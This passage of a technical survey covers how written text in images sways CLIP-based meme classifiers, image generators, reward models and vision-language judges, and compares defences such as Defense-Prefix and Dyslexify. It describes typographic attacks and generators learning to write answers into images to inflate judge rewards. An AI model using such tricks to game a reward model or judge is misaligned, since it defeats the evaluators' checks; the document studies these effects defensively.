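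They also tried two defences with UNITER. Contrastive training teaches the model to give a meme and a slightly altered copy similar embeddings. Adversarial training adds small disturbances to the embeddings during training. The figures are average changes in macro-F1 points on edited memes, compared with undefended UNITER.

| Defence | MAMI | Hateful Memes | HarMeme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training | −7.8 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
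| Adversarial training | −3.2 | +2.3 | +0.5 |
| Average of both models' outputs | −2.3 | +2.5 | +0.9 |

On HarMeme, the best defence recovered less than a tenth of the 9.9 points lost to the edits. On Hateful Memes, the gain of 2.5 points was larger than the original loss of 0.8, so the extra training probably improved the model in general. The defences worsened results on MAMI, which the researchers attribute to the low quality of its images.

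### Changing the words or changing the picture

Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024), in *Text or Image*, tested edits that do change whether a meme is hateful. They took 100 hateful memes showing well-known people and made harmless versions by rewriting the text or replacing the person. They then tested the RoBERTa and ResNet model, trained separately on each of three datasets.

| Training data | F1 on changed text | F1 on changed pictures |
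|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| MAMI | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| HarMeme | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Across all versions of the test, F1 averaged 0.18 higher on changed text than on changed pictures. The model often changed its label when new words made a meme harmless, but kept it when a new picture did. This is consistent with *HateProof*, where picture edits did more damage, because a classifier can ignore what a picture shows and still fail when noise corrupts its input.

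The researchers also hid words and patches of the picture and measured how the output changed, to estimate how much each contributed to the verdicts. Text accounted for 83% of the contribution on average. They cite an earlier study of COVID-19 memes that found the picture mattered twice as much as the text, so the balance may depend on the data and the measurement method.

The classifier tested on changed memes did not use CLIP. Only a tool that wrote descriptions of pictures for other experiments did. A CLIP-based classifier might depend on words even more, because its image encoder can read them too. It might also recognise the people in the pictures better than ResNet does.

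### Separating near-identical memes

In a CLIP-based classifier, a hateful meme and its confounder often have similar embeddings because they share a picture or a caption. Mei and colleagues added retrieval-guided training to Hate-CLIPper to try to separate the two.

For each training meme, the program searches the training set for the most similar meme with the same label and the most similar one with the opposite label. The second is often a confounder. If g is the meme's embedding, g⁺ the match with the same label and g⁻ any meme with the opposite label, the added loss is

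−log [ exp(sim(g, g⁺)) / (exp(sim(g, g⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(g, g⁻))) ]

where sim is cosine similarity. The sum covers the closest opposite example and the other memes in the batch with the opposite label. Suppose there is only one of these, with a similarity of 0.9, while the matching example has a similarity of 0.8. The loss is 0.74. Pushing the opposite example's similarity down to −0.8 reduces the loss to 0.18.

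This raised AUROC from 85.5 to 87.0 and accuracy from 76.0% to 78.8%. In three examples the researchers chose, similarities between hateful memes and their confounders fell from between 0.70 and 0.91 to between −0.57 and −1.00. Accuracy on a set of only 24 confounder memes rose from 66.7% to 83.3%, or four more correct answers.

The method teaches the model which small changes matter, but it doesn't directly teach it to ignore the rest. A degraded caption with the same meaning could still move a meme towards the wrong group. Contrastive training like that in *HateProof* has the opposite aim, keeping altered copies together, so a developer could try combining the two methods.

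Retrieval also allows an operator to update the classifier without retraining it, by adding new labelled memes to the collection. Each meme is then classified by a vote among the labels of the nearest examples. Mei and colleagues tested this with a model trained on HarMeme that retrieved labelled examples from Hateful Memes, and it reached an AUROC of 66.6 on Hateful Memes. Hate-CLIPper without the added training reached 54.4, little better than guessing.

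### Systems from 2025 and 2026

The same group later applied retrieval-guided training to language models that accept images. In *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters had the best result on Hateful Memes.

| System | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hate-CLIPper with retrieval-guided training | 87.0 | 78.8% |
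| Qwen2-VL, ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3 | 78.6% |
| Qwen2-VL, retrieval-guided training | 91.1 | 82.1% |

The improvement over the CLIP-based system therefore came from combining the larger model with the new training. Qwen2-VL still receives each caption both in the picture and as a transcript. Its accuracy on Hateful Memes fell to 69.3% when the researchers fine-tuned it on HarMeme instead, even though it could retrieve labelled examples from Hateful Memes.

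The final version of the paper, *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025), reports that this approach resists adversarial attacks better than ordinary fine-tuning. This relative improvement doesn't establish how often an edited caption still changes the classification.

Developers also still use CLIP itself. *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge* (2025) uses a larger model to generate background knowledge about a meme, then encodes it with CLIP for a simple classifier. *GatedCLIP* (Guo, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) uses a small network to weight the picture and the text. It reached an AUROC of 66 on Hateful Memes, compared with 49 for its CLIP baseline. Mei and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP baseline had already reached 79.8, so much of the gain probably comes from a weak baseline.

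*ExPO-HM* (2025) and *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) train models to explain their decisions. An explanation could help a moderator notice that a model has misread an edited caption, as long as it reflects how the model reached its decision.

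## Image generation: prompts written into the picture, and pictures steered by text

The systems described so far score existing images, but an image generator can make new ones that score highly. If writing the prompt in the picture raises the score, the generator may add lettering that nobody asked for.

### How VQGAN+CLIP draws a prompt

VQGAN+CLIP, which became public in 2021, is an early example of CLIP guidance. It joins CLIP to VQGAN, a network that turns a grid of codes into an image, and needs no further training of either. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe the procedure:

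1. Start with a random code z.
2. Let VQGAN turn z into an image, G(z).
3. Make many altered copies of the image by cropping, mirroring, tilting and recolouring it and adding noise.
4. Encode the copies with CLIP and measure the angle between each embedding and the prompt's.
5. Change z slightly in the direction that reduces the angles, and return to step 2.

The program repeats this 400 times. If aⱼ(G(z)) is the j-th altered copy and t is the prompt, it lowers

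L(z) = average over j of [arccos s(aⱼ(G(z)), t)]² + λ · average of z²

A smaller angle means a higher CLIP score. The second term keeps the code simple, which reduces patches of unwanted texture. Averaging over many copies makes each step less erratic than using a single image.

The method worked well on descriptive prompts such as "a colored pencil drawing of a waterfall". On 12 prompts, people rated the match between prompt and image at 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the best competing system. When the prompt was a single word, however, it often wrote the word into the image as well as drawing what the word described.

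### Why writing the word raises the score

CLIP can give a picture of a word as high a score as a picture of the thing the word names. In Lin and colleagues' test of OpenAI's ViT-B/32, pictures of single words matched the typed words as closely, on average, as images in the Moonworks Lunara dataset match their captions. The comparison is rough because full captions differ from single words, but lettering clearly produces a high score.

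The program can draw both the word and the object in the same image. Suppose the prompt is "peas", and the unfinished image has a green blob in one place and a stroke like a "p" in another. Rounding the blob would raise the score by 0.002, and completing the letter would raise it by 0.001. The changes affect different parts of the image, so a single step can make both and gain about 0.003. After hundreds of steps, the image may contain both peas and the word "peas".

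Mirroring some of the copies should make lettering less effective, because CLIP reads backwards text badly. Lettering can still work, though, since the other copies remain readable.

### How often the prompt appears in the image

Materzyńska and colleagues measured how often a prompt appears as text in the generated image, using 1,000 real English words and 1,000 nonsense strings as prompts. They ran text recognition on each image and counted a detection if the recognized word covered more than 10% of the image and shared at least two letters with the prompt.

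They compared ordinary CLIP with two projections, which are matrices trained to keep either the spelling or the visual meaning in CLIP's embeddings. The "learn to spell" projection produced 25.43 percentage points more detections than ordinary CLIP and 54.92 points more than "forget to spell", whose rate was close to zero. That gives these approximate rates over all the prompts:

| Embeddings used for the score | Images with detected prompt text |
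|---|---|
| "Learn to spell" | 55% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 30% |
| "Forget to spell" | Close to 0% |

Images generated with ordinary CLIP were more likely to contain lettering when the prompt was a nonsense string than when it was a real word. This is probably because a string such as "vfnpcd" names nothing to draw, so the program has little besides spelling to raise CLIP's score, whereas for "peas" it can also use colour and shape. Spelling out a random string does raise the score, because CLIP can match pictures of such strings to the typed text.

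If the two shared letters can be anywhere in the word, two random six-letter strings would meet that part of the counting rule more than a third of the time, so some badly misread words may have counted as the prompt. The rule's 10% requirement also excludes small lettering, even when it is legible.

The "forget to spell" images still contained text-like texture despite the near-zero rate, and it looked more like Asian scripts than the Latin alphabet. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) found something similar with a different correction, which adds a learned prefix to the prompt. VQGAN+CLIP had written "peas", "corn" and "flower" in its images, but with the prefix it wrote nonsense strings. CLIP may associate some prompts with the general look of printed text as well as with particular letters, and these corrections seem to remove mainly the letters.

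### Words on an input image

Some generators take an image as well as a prompt. UnCLIP, the design behind OpenAI's DALL-E 2, can produce variations of a picture from its CLIP embedding. IP-Adapter adds a similar image input to existing generators such as Stable Diffusion. Both use the embedding to guide generation, without having to maximise a CLIP score, so any effect that lettering in the original picture has on the embedding can carry over into the new one.

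Misleading text in an image can affect a generator less than CLIP's labels suggest. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), which introduced unCLIP, gave the generator the embedding of an image of an apple with the word "iPod" on it. CLIP gave "Granny Smith" a probability near zero, but the generator still usually produced pictures of apples. This fits the earlier finding that an embedding keeps information about both the object and the word.

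Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on a larger scale in *Not Just Text*. They typed words on 1,000 photographs of faces and gave the images to unCLIP and to IP-Adapter with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX. They prompted only for the look of a faded film photograph. They then measured the CLIP score between each new image and the typed word, and compared it with the score for an image made from the same photograph without the word.

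Nouns such as "hat" and "glasses" raised the score by about 0.05 on average, while adjectives and verbs raised it by 0.01 to 0.02. A hat is easier to add to a portrait than a confused look or a grimace, which may explain part of the difference. The smallest lettering had no effect, probably because the encoder shrinks the image before processing it. The word's position made little difference.

Using CLIP scores as the measure weakens these results, because if a generator copied the word "hat" into its output, the score for "hat" would rise even if nobody in the picture wore one. The paper's example images show that typed words can change what a generator draws, but the average scores combine such changes with copied lettering. Covering any text in the output before scoring it, or using an object detector to look for hats, would separate the two.

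Cheng and colleagues also hid near-black words in black borders above and below the photographs. Across six words, scores rose by an average of only 0.006 to 0.012. For "hat", nearly all of the rise came from FLUX, whose score rose by 0.036, while the other three systems' scores changed by less than 0.004 in either direction.

Adding "ignore text" to the prompt didn't help. Filters that check the typed prompt also fail, because the prompt is harmless and the unwanted word is in the picture. Stable Diffusion 3 was less sensitive to words in the picture. It encodes the input picture with an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and rebuild images) instead of CLIP.

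### Choosing the best of several images

A program can also generate many candidate images and keep the one with the highest score. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) tests CLIP as one of the scorers for this kind of search. Its CLIP score multiplies the cosine similarity by 2.5 and sets negative values to zero, which changes the scale but not the order of images with positive scores.

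Choosing the image with the highest CLIP score from a batch can make a rare flaw common. Suppose 5% of a generator's images have the prompt's main word written on them, and that this adds 0.03 to the score, close to the effect that Lin and colleagues estimated for text in LAION images. If the scores otherwise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, the top-scoring image in a batch of 20 will have the word on it about 31% of the time. An operator could fix this by choosing a different scorer, without changing the generator.

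### Learning to write for a reward

Reinforcement learning makes a more lasting change. The program generates images, scores them with a reward model and adjusts the generator so that high-scoring images become more likely. If writing the answer into the image earns a high reward, the generator can learn to do it even though the program never computes a gradient through the reward model. A few images with suitable marks are enough to start this learning.

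In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LLaVA as part of the reward. LLaVA described each generated image, and another program measured how closely the description matched the prompt. For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write text resembling the number. One image has "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles.

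Counting prompts probably encourage this trick because drawing exactly six turtles is hard for the generator, whereas a roughly written "six" can be enough for the judge. Black and colleagues call it a typographic attack, though no person designed it, and they don't report how often it happened. In their main experiments, they handled this kind of problem by manually choosing the last saved version of each generator before its images began to deteriorate.

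### How much text sways a judge

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the incentive in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*. They asked vision-language models to score how well 500 generated images followed the instructions used to generate them, then wrote the full instruction on each image and asked again. They also tried other changes, including a plain black border. The table gives the lowest and highest change in average score across five kinds of picture.

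| Judge | Instruction written on image | Black border |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +4.0% to +7.0% | +1.6% to +11.1% |
| GPT-4o | +7.5% to +44.1% | −6.1% to +13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +5.8% to +12.6% | +0.8% to +5.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +39.1% to +109.6% | +1.2% to +20.9% |

LLaVA was by far the easiest to influence, which fits the turtle example. A border with no words had about as much effect on GPT-4.1 as the instruction did, so GPT-4.1's small gains are weak evidence that the words mattered. All of these judges are now old.

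Telling the judge to disregard superficial changes barely helped. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average gain from the instruction written into the image fell from 5.8% to 5.3%. Hwang and colleagues report that altered images won more head-to-head comparisons, but they seem to have used whichever alteration worked best for each image type. That was often the black border, so the result can't be attributed to text alone.

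### Unrequested text in a 2026 generator

Lettering still appears as a side effect of training. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator, on rewards for human preference and for following the prompt. They examined 205 failures and found two recurring problems: garbled or unrequested text, such as meaningless strings on a napkin, and a drift towards photographic realism when the prompt asked for a different style.

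Unlike the text in the turtle example, the strings on the napkin didn't spell the prompt, so the reward model can't have treated them as the answer. It may have given higher scores to images with text-like detail. CLIP probably isn't the cause, because the best model at that stage used a preference reward based on Qwen3.6-27B, a multimodal language model.

A simple penalty for text would be a mistake, since many users ask for signs and posters. Ban and colleagues therefore use a veto that applies only where text would conflict with the prompt. If r is the preference reward after normalisation, and v is 1 when a detector finds unwanted text and 0 otherwise, the new reward is

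r′ = r − v · max(r, 0)

A reward of 1.2 becomes 0 if the image has unwanted text, while a reward of −0.4 stays the same. An image without unwanted text gets no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward just by passing the detector's check.

The veto worked better than adding the detector's verdict to the reward as a bonus. Judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model trained with the veto beat the original FLUX.2-dev in 63.5% of comparisons, against 52.6% for the one trained with the bonus. (Both figures also reflect a second detector, for unwanted realism.)

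But the model trained with neither had already won 64.2%, so the veto didn't improve overall quality. Clean lettering did account for more of the wins with the veto (9%) than without it (3%). The final model, which averages the weights of the two versions, won 66.0%.

On the Arena leaderboard, which ranks generators by human votes in blind comparisons, the original model was rated 1133, the model trained without the veto 1190, and the final model 1202. The 12-point difference between the two trained models is smaller than the final rating's margin of error, so the votes are little evidence that removing the text made people like the images more.

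Generators exploit other rewards in other ways. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro with several rewards and found distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs, under all of them. They don't list lettering among the common failures. HPS, a preference model made by fine-tuning CLIP, preferred the undistorted image in only 108 of 202 pairs, hardly better than chance. A generator can exploit a reward that misses such distortions without putting any text in the image.

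### What current generators still take from CLIP

Many older generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, process the typed prompt with CLIP's text encoder. Newer ones often use a language model instead. For example, FLUX.2-dev uses Mistral Small 3.1, and Ideogram 4 uses Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. This can help a generator follow long prompts, but it doesn't directly affect how a separate reward model responds to words in the finished picture.

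Guiding each image with gradients from a scorer is also slow. In a test by Black and colleagues, one such method took almost two minutes per image with a scorer based on CLIP embeddings, compared with four seconds for a generator already trained on that kind of score. Training the generator moves the extra computation to an earlier stage, and any bias in the scorer then enters during training instead.

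CLIP is still common among the rewards used to align diffusion models. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) uses CLIP's cosine similarity between prompt and image as one reward. It also uses PickScore, a preference model built on CLIP, and a separate text-recognition reward for prompts that ask for particular words. The text-recognition reward encourages correct spelling where the user wants text, but it does not discourage text the user hasn't asked for.

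Strong generators may gain little from such rewards. Ban and colleagues also trained FLUX.2-dev with an existing recipe that combines CLIP scores, PickScore and HPSv2 with checks on objects and spelling. The trained model won only 29% of comparisons with the original.

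## Making CLIP embeddings ignore written words

Developers can correct a trained CLIP model instead of covering the text in every image. They can apply a matrix to the output embeddings, add a learned token to each label, or switch off the parts of the image encoder that carry text information.

| Correction | What it changes | Data it needs | What happens to stored image embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
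| "Forget to spell" | Image and text embeddings | ImageNet photographs, about 182,000 English words and nonsense strings | The operator multiplies each one by a matrix |
| Defense-Prefix | Label embeddings only | ImageNet-100, plain and with wrong labels printed on | They stay the same |
| Dyslexify | Image embeddings only | ImageNet-100, plain and printed, and 10,000 other photographs with added text | The operator encodes every image again |

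### The "forget to spell" projection

Materzyńska and colleagues made this correction for ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have 512 numbers. For each ImageNet photograph, they made a copy with a string printed on it and a separate picture of the string alone. Half of the strings were English words and half were nonsense. They encoded the pictures, the class name and the typed string with CLIP, then trained a single matrix W on the resulting embeddings, leaving CLIP's weights unchanged.

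The training rewards W for keeping the printed photograph close to the plain one and to the class name. It penalises W for keeping the printed photograph close to the string. W shortens every embedding to 256 numbers, and the new score is

s(x, t) = cosine similarity of W f(x) and W g(t)

The table shows how often each version found the right match. The last three rows use English words.

| Match | CLIP | "Forget to spell" | Same, without the orthogonality term |
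|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photograph to class name | 56.72% | 50.37% | 12.89% |
| Printed photograph to class name | 33.04% | 40.62% | 9.40% |
| Printed photograph to its plain original | 89.97% | 97.84% | 23.48% |
| Printed photograph to the typed word | 62.57% | 0.18% | 0.01% |
| Picture of a word to the typed word | 76.27% | 1.39% | 0.01% |

The projection nearly eliminated matches with the printed word, but lowered accuracy on plain ImageNet photographs by about 6 points. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading notes, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%, or 50 more correct answers. The correction carried over to these real notes even though the projection was trained only on text added by computer.

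### Why the matrix has to be nearly orthogonal

The training loss includes the penalty

γ ‖I − W Wᵀ‖

which is zero when the rows of W have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Such a matrix keeps 256 directions of the embedding at their original scale and drops the rest. It can't stretch one kept direction at the expense of another, so differences between images along those directions survive. (With 512 rows, W would only rotate the space, and every score would stay the same.)

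Without the penalty, W can lower its training loss by stretching a few useful directions and shrinking the others. Suppose two very different photographs have the coordinates (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) along two kept directions, which gives them a cosine similarity of −0.28. If W multiplies the first coordinate by ten, the similarity rises to 0.97, and the two embeddings point in almost the same direction.

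The coordinates are invented, but the last column of the table fits this account. The matrix trained without the penalty removed most of the picture along with the printed word. When Materzyńska and colleagues used that matrix to guide an image generator, the images collapsed into a single pattern on a red background.

### Spelling in 64 dimensions

The "learn to spell" projection has the opposite goals. Materzyńska and colleagues tried sizes from 32 to 512 dimensions, and 64 worked best for matching pictures of nonsense strings to the typed strings. The final version matched 88.15% of them, compared with 61.88% for the full embedding. The projection's accuracy on ImageNet was 0.19%, close to guessing.

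It also kept most of CLIP's ability to read words in photographs. On IIIT5K, a collection of cropped photographs of words, it chose the right word from 1,000 options 64.56% of the time, compared with 69.43% for the full embedding.

Although 64 dimensions are enough to hold most of the spelling information, the other 448 may still contain some. The projection for forgetting worked best with 256 dimensions, and it still lost some accuracy on plain photographs. It also removed nonsense strings more completely than real words. Afterwards, a picture of a real word still matched its typed form 1.39% of the time, compared with 0.09% for nonsense strings. One likely reason is that the embedding of the word "pizza" is partly aligned with the embeddings of actual pizzas, so a matrix that preserves information about pizzas also preserves a little about the word.

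### Defense-Prefix: one learned token before the class name

CLIP's text encoder converts each word of a label into a vector before it processes the whole sentence. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* inserts an invented word directly before the class name, between "a" and "dog" in "a photo of a dog". Training adjusts only that word's vector.

It uses two losses. The defence loss is large when the model mislabels a photograph with a wrong class name printed on it. The identity loss is large when the prefix changes the label probabilities for a plain photograph. The total is

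L = L(defence) + 3 · L(identity)

Average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.55% to 55.43% without the identity loss, but only to 60.91% with it. Even with the identity loss, the drop was larger for some tasks, such as almost 4 points on a dataset of textures. Adding more tokens reduced accuracy further, and with three it was 47.3% on ordinary images.

Changing the labels can help even though the image embedding still reflects the printed word, but only if the prefix shifts different labels in different ways. It can do this because the text encoder processes the prefix together with the class name. If the prefix added the same vector p to every label's embedding, each label's dot product with the image embedding f(x) would change by f(x) · p, and the order of the labels would stay the same apart from small effects of normalisation.

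The same paper compares Defense-Prefix with the projection and with PAINT, which fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked photographs and then averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. All four rows use ViT-B/32.

| Method | Ten ordinary datasets | Same datasets with wrong labels printed | Materzyńska's photographs | PAINT's photographs | RTA-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
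| CLIP | 61.55% | 34.59% | 43.27% | 50.00% | 47.20% |
| "Forget to spell" | 49.50% | 37.44% | 77.78% | 55.45% | 57.60% |
| PAINT | 59.63% | 49.93% | 53.22% | 58.18% | 53.60% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91% | 44.20% | 71.93% | 63.64% | 58.00% |

The projection looks much worse here than in its own paper. It lost 12 points on the ordinary datasets, probably because it was trained on ImageNet and discarded details that matter for other images. On a dataset of car models, its accuracy fell from 58.72% to 40.33%, and it did worse than plain CLIP even when the pictures had wrong labels printed on them. Its lead on Materzyńska's photographs is ten of the 171 images in that version of the set.

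Defense-Prefix also works with other models that use the same text encoder. One is RegionCLIP, which detects objects by comparing parts of an image with class names. On images with misleading text, Defense-Prefix raised RegionCLIP's AP50, a standard detection score, from 25.0 to 41.0 when the researchers supplied the correct object outlines. When RegionCLIP had to find the objects itself, the score rose only from 11.0 to 14.4.

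### Dyslexify: switching off the heads that carry text

Most CLIP image encoders split a picture into patches and process them in layers, together with an extra "class token" that becomes the final embedding. Each layer has several attention heads, which gather information from the patches into the class token. Each head draws more from some patches than from others.

*Dyslexify* first traces where text information reaches the class token. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the token at every layer, some to identify the object and others to identify a printed word. Accuracy for objects rose gradually, while accuracy for words stayed low through the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and passed 99% at the last layer.

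To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head a score:

T = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches

averaged over the photographs. The correction then proceeds in four steps:

1. Rank the heads by T.
2. Set the next head's contribution to the class token to zero.
3. Keep it at zero if accuracy on printed ImageNet-100 photographs improves, and otherwise restore it.
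4. Stop when accuracy on plain photographs has fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have failed to help.

None of this uses gradient training, though it does need labelled images. The table shows the changes in percentage points for OpenCLIP models.

| Encoder | Heads switched off | RTA-100 | Printed ImageNet-100 | Plain ImageNet-100 | Reading words (IIIT5K, short list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
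| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | +12.0 | +19.9 | +0.6 | −30.5 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | +16.6 | +20.3 | −0.2 | −30.3 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | +15.2 | +21.3 | −0.3 | −12.2 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | +12.0 | +22.1 | −0.7 | −13.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | +11.9 | +16.7 | −0.3 | −20.4 |

The largest loss on ordinary images was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on aircraft models. With the same encoder, Defense-Prefix scored much higher than Dyslexify on Materzyńska's photographs (82.8% against 60.6%) but lower on RTA-100 (62.2% against 71.0%), so neither is clearly the stronger defence.

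Dyslexify also helped a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. Adding misleading text to the images in one melanoma dataset lowered the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Dyslexify raised accuracy on the altered images to 81.4% and left accuracy on the original images almost unchanged.

Detecting text and blurring it, a simpler defence than Dyslexify, gave accuracies 1.7 to 10.8 points higher on printed ImageNet-100, with almost no loss on plain photographs. However, the detector has to run on every new image, whereas Dyslexify adds no computation once the attention heads are turned off.

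### Faster ways to find the heads

Testing heads one at a time is slow. On an H200 processor, Dyslexify took about an hour for ViT-B and six and a half hours for ViT-L, though the researchers report that a smaller sample of images gives nearly the same heads. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, cut the search to under a minute. Their program picks random directions in each head's output, measures how much the patches with text contribute to those directions, and switches off the heads whose results stand out from others in their layer.

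In November 2026, Liu and colleagues published a second method, which learns a dictionary of features for each attention head. Features for objects respond to similar pictures, such as Siamese cats, while features for text respond to unrelated pictures that contain lettering. The method identifies text heads without labels by using a low "clarity score", which means that the pictures a feature responds to have little in common. An adaptive version switches off a selected head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text.

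The next table averages results over five OpenCLIP encoders, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. The middle column uses the edited ImageNet-100 photographs described earlier.

| Method | RTA-100 | Words edited into the scene | Plain ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.1% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | 66.1% | 71.4% | 81.3% |
| Random directions | 71.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
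| Clarity score | 69.9% | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| Clarity score, adaptive | 67.7% | 74.8% | 81.4% |

The quick July method did slightly better on both attack sets than the clarity score, which requires training a dictionary. The adaptive version is most useful for ViT-bigG/14, where it reduced the loss on plain photographs from 3.3 points to 0.4.

The table leaves out two smaller sets of photographs on which the November paper reports its largest gains. The percentages for those sets imply that the new methods and the older ones used different numbers of images, for example 160 and 180 of Materzyńska's photographs. Dyslexify's own paper reports a higher average on RTA-100, 68.5%, after a search with more data.

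### Whether reading and seeing are separable

Materzyńska and colleagues conclude that their projections cleanly separate spelling from the processing of natural images. The strongest evidence is that, after the correction, a photograph with a word printed on it was easier to match with its plain original, and the word almost disappeared. It also matters which attention heads are switched off. When Liu and colleagues switched off random sets of heads, equal in size to the chosen ones, accuracy on attacked images changed by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, and accuracy on plain images fell by 4 to 12 points.

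But the separation is only partial. After Dyslexify, ViT-H could still pick the right word from the short list for 51% of the IIIT5K images, so text information must also reach the embedding through heads that remain on. Dyslexify suppresses enough of this information to prevent many wrong labels, but does not remove all of it.

The selected heads also seem to respond to the look of writing more than to words. In ViT-B/16, scrambled letter shapes gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words (correlation 0.98). Even a blank border around the picture gave a ranking that predicted fairly well which heads to switch off in that model. These heads may therefore have other functions too, though "text heads" is a convenient name for them.

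The results are less clear in language models that accept images, because these models receive the image patches as well as, or instead of, a class token. Switching off selected heads in their image encoders raised average accuracy on questions with misleading text by 1.0 to 1.7 points for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, and by at most 0.2 for InternVL3.5. In a later comparison on one model, switching off random heads worked about as well as switching off selected ones, except on the hardest questions. For InternVL3.5, the selected heads also varied between training runs, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this encoder may have no localised text circuit.

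### Choosing a correction for a working system

Whether a correction improves overall accuracy depends on how many images contain misleading text. If it gains g points on those images and loses ℓ points on the rest, it helps when their share p satisfies

p > ℓ / (g + ℓ)

On the ten datasets in the ViT-B/32 comparison, Defense-Prefix gains 9.61 points on images with a wrong label printed on them and loses 0.64 on images without one, so it improves overall accuracy once about 6% of images have a wrong label. The projection gains 2.85 and loses 12.05, so its threshold is 81%. Both thresholds ignore images with correct text, such as product packages, where reading the text helps and a correction could reduce accuracy more.

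Defense-Prefix suits a labeller with a fixed list of classes, because the operator computes the new label embeddings once and doesn't have to change the images. In a search engine, it would also leave the index unchanged, as PicCollage's change to the query does, but the program would have to work out which word in a free-form query names the object. Defense-Prefix can't help a moderation classifier that takes only an image embedding, because there is no label to add the prefix to.

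The projection and Dyslexify both change the image embeddings, but the projection takes much less work to apply to an existing collection. An operator with 200 million stored embeddings can multiply each one by W without opening the original images, and the shorter vectors take half the space. Dyslexify changes the encoder, so the operator has to re-encode every image. A classifier trained on the old embeddings would need retraining after the projection, and its threshold would at least need rechecking after Dyslexify.

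These corrections are all poor choices for tasks that depend on reading text, such as finding a restaurant by its sign, searching scanned pages or detecting slurs. A system could keep the original embedding for those tasks and a corrected one for the rest. With the projection, storing both would take 50% more space than storing the original alone.

Replacing the encoder may be simpler than correcting it. Westerhoff and colleagues collected 1,162 photographs covering 660 kinds of object. On these, an uncorrected SigLIP ViT-B/16 chose the right object 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for an OpenCLIP model of the same size trained on LAION-2B. None of the comparisons above used these photographs, and no published test appears to apply the corrections to SigLIP 2 for labelling or search. Liu and colleagues also leave open how well their methods work on heavily distorted or very faint lettering.

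*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* gives the image encoder a written instruction, for example to attend to the type of fruit or to the text, so the model doesn't have to be permanently set to read or ignore words. The Google researchers trained a SigLIP encoder on 16.4 million sets of an image, a question and an answer. Accuracy on a small group of benchmark questions about text rose from 26.7% to 66.7%, so the method preserves the ability to read. They illustrate its resistance to misleading words with an example, which is much weaker evidence than an attack benchmark. The embedding also depends on the instruction, so a search engine would need a separate index for each instruction it supports.
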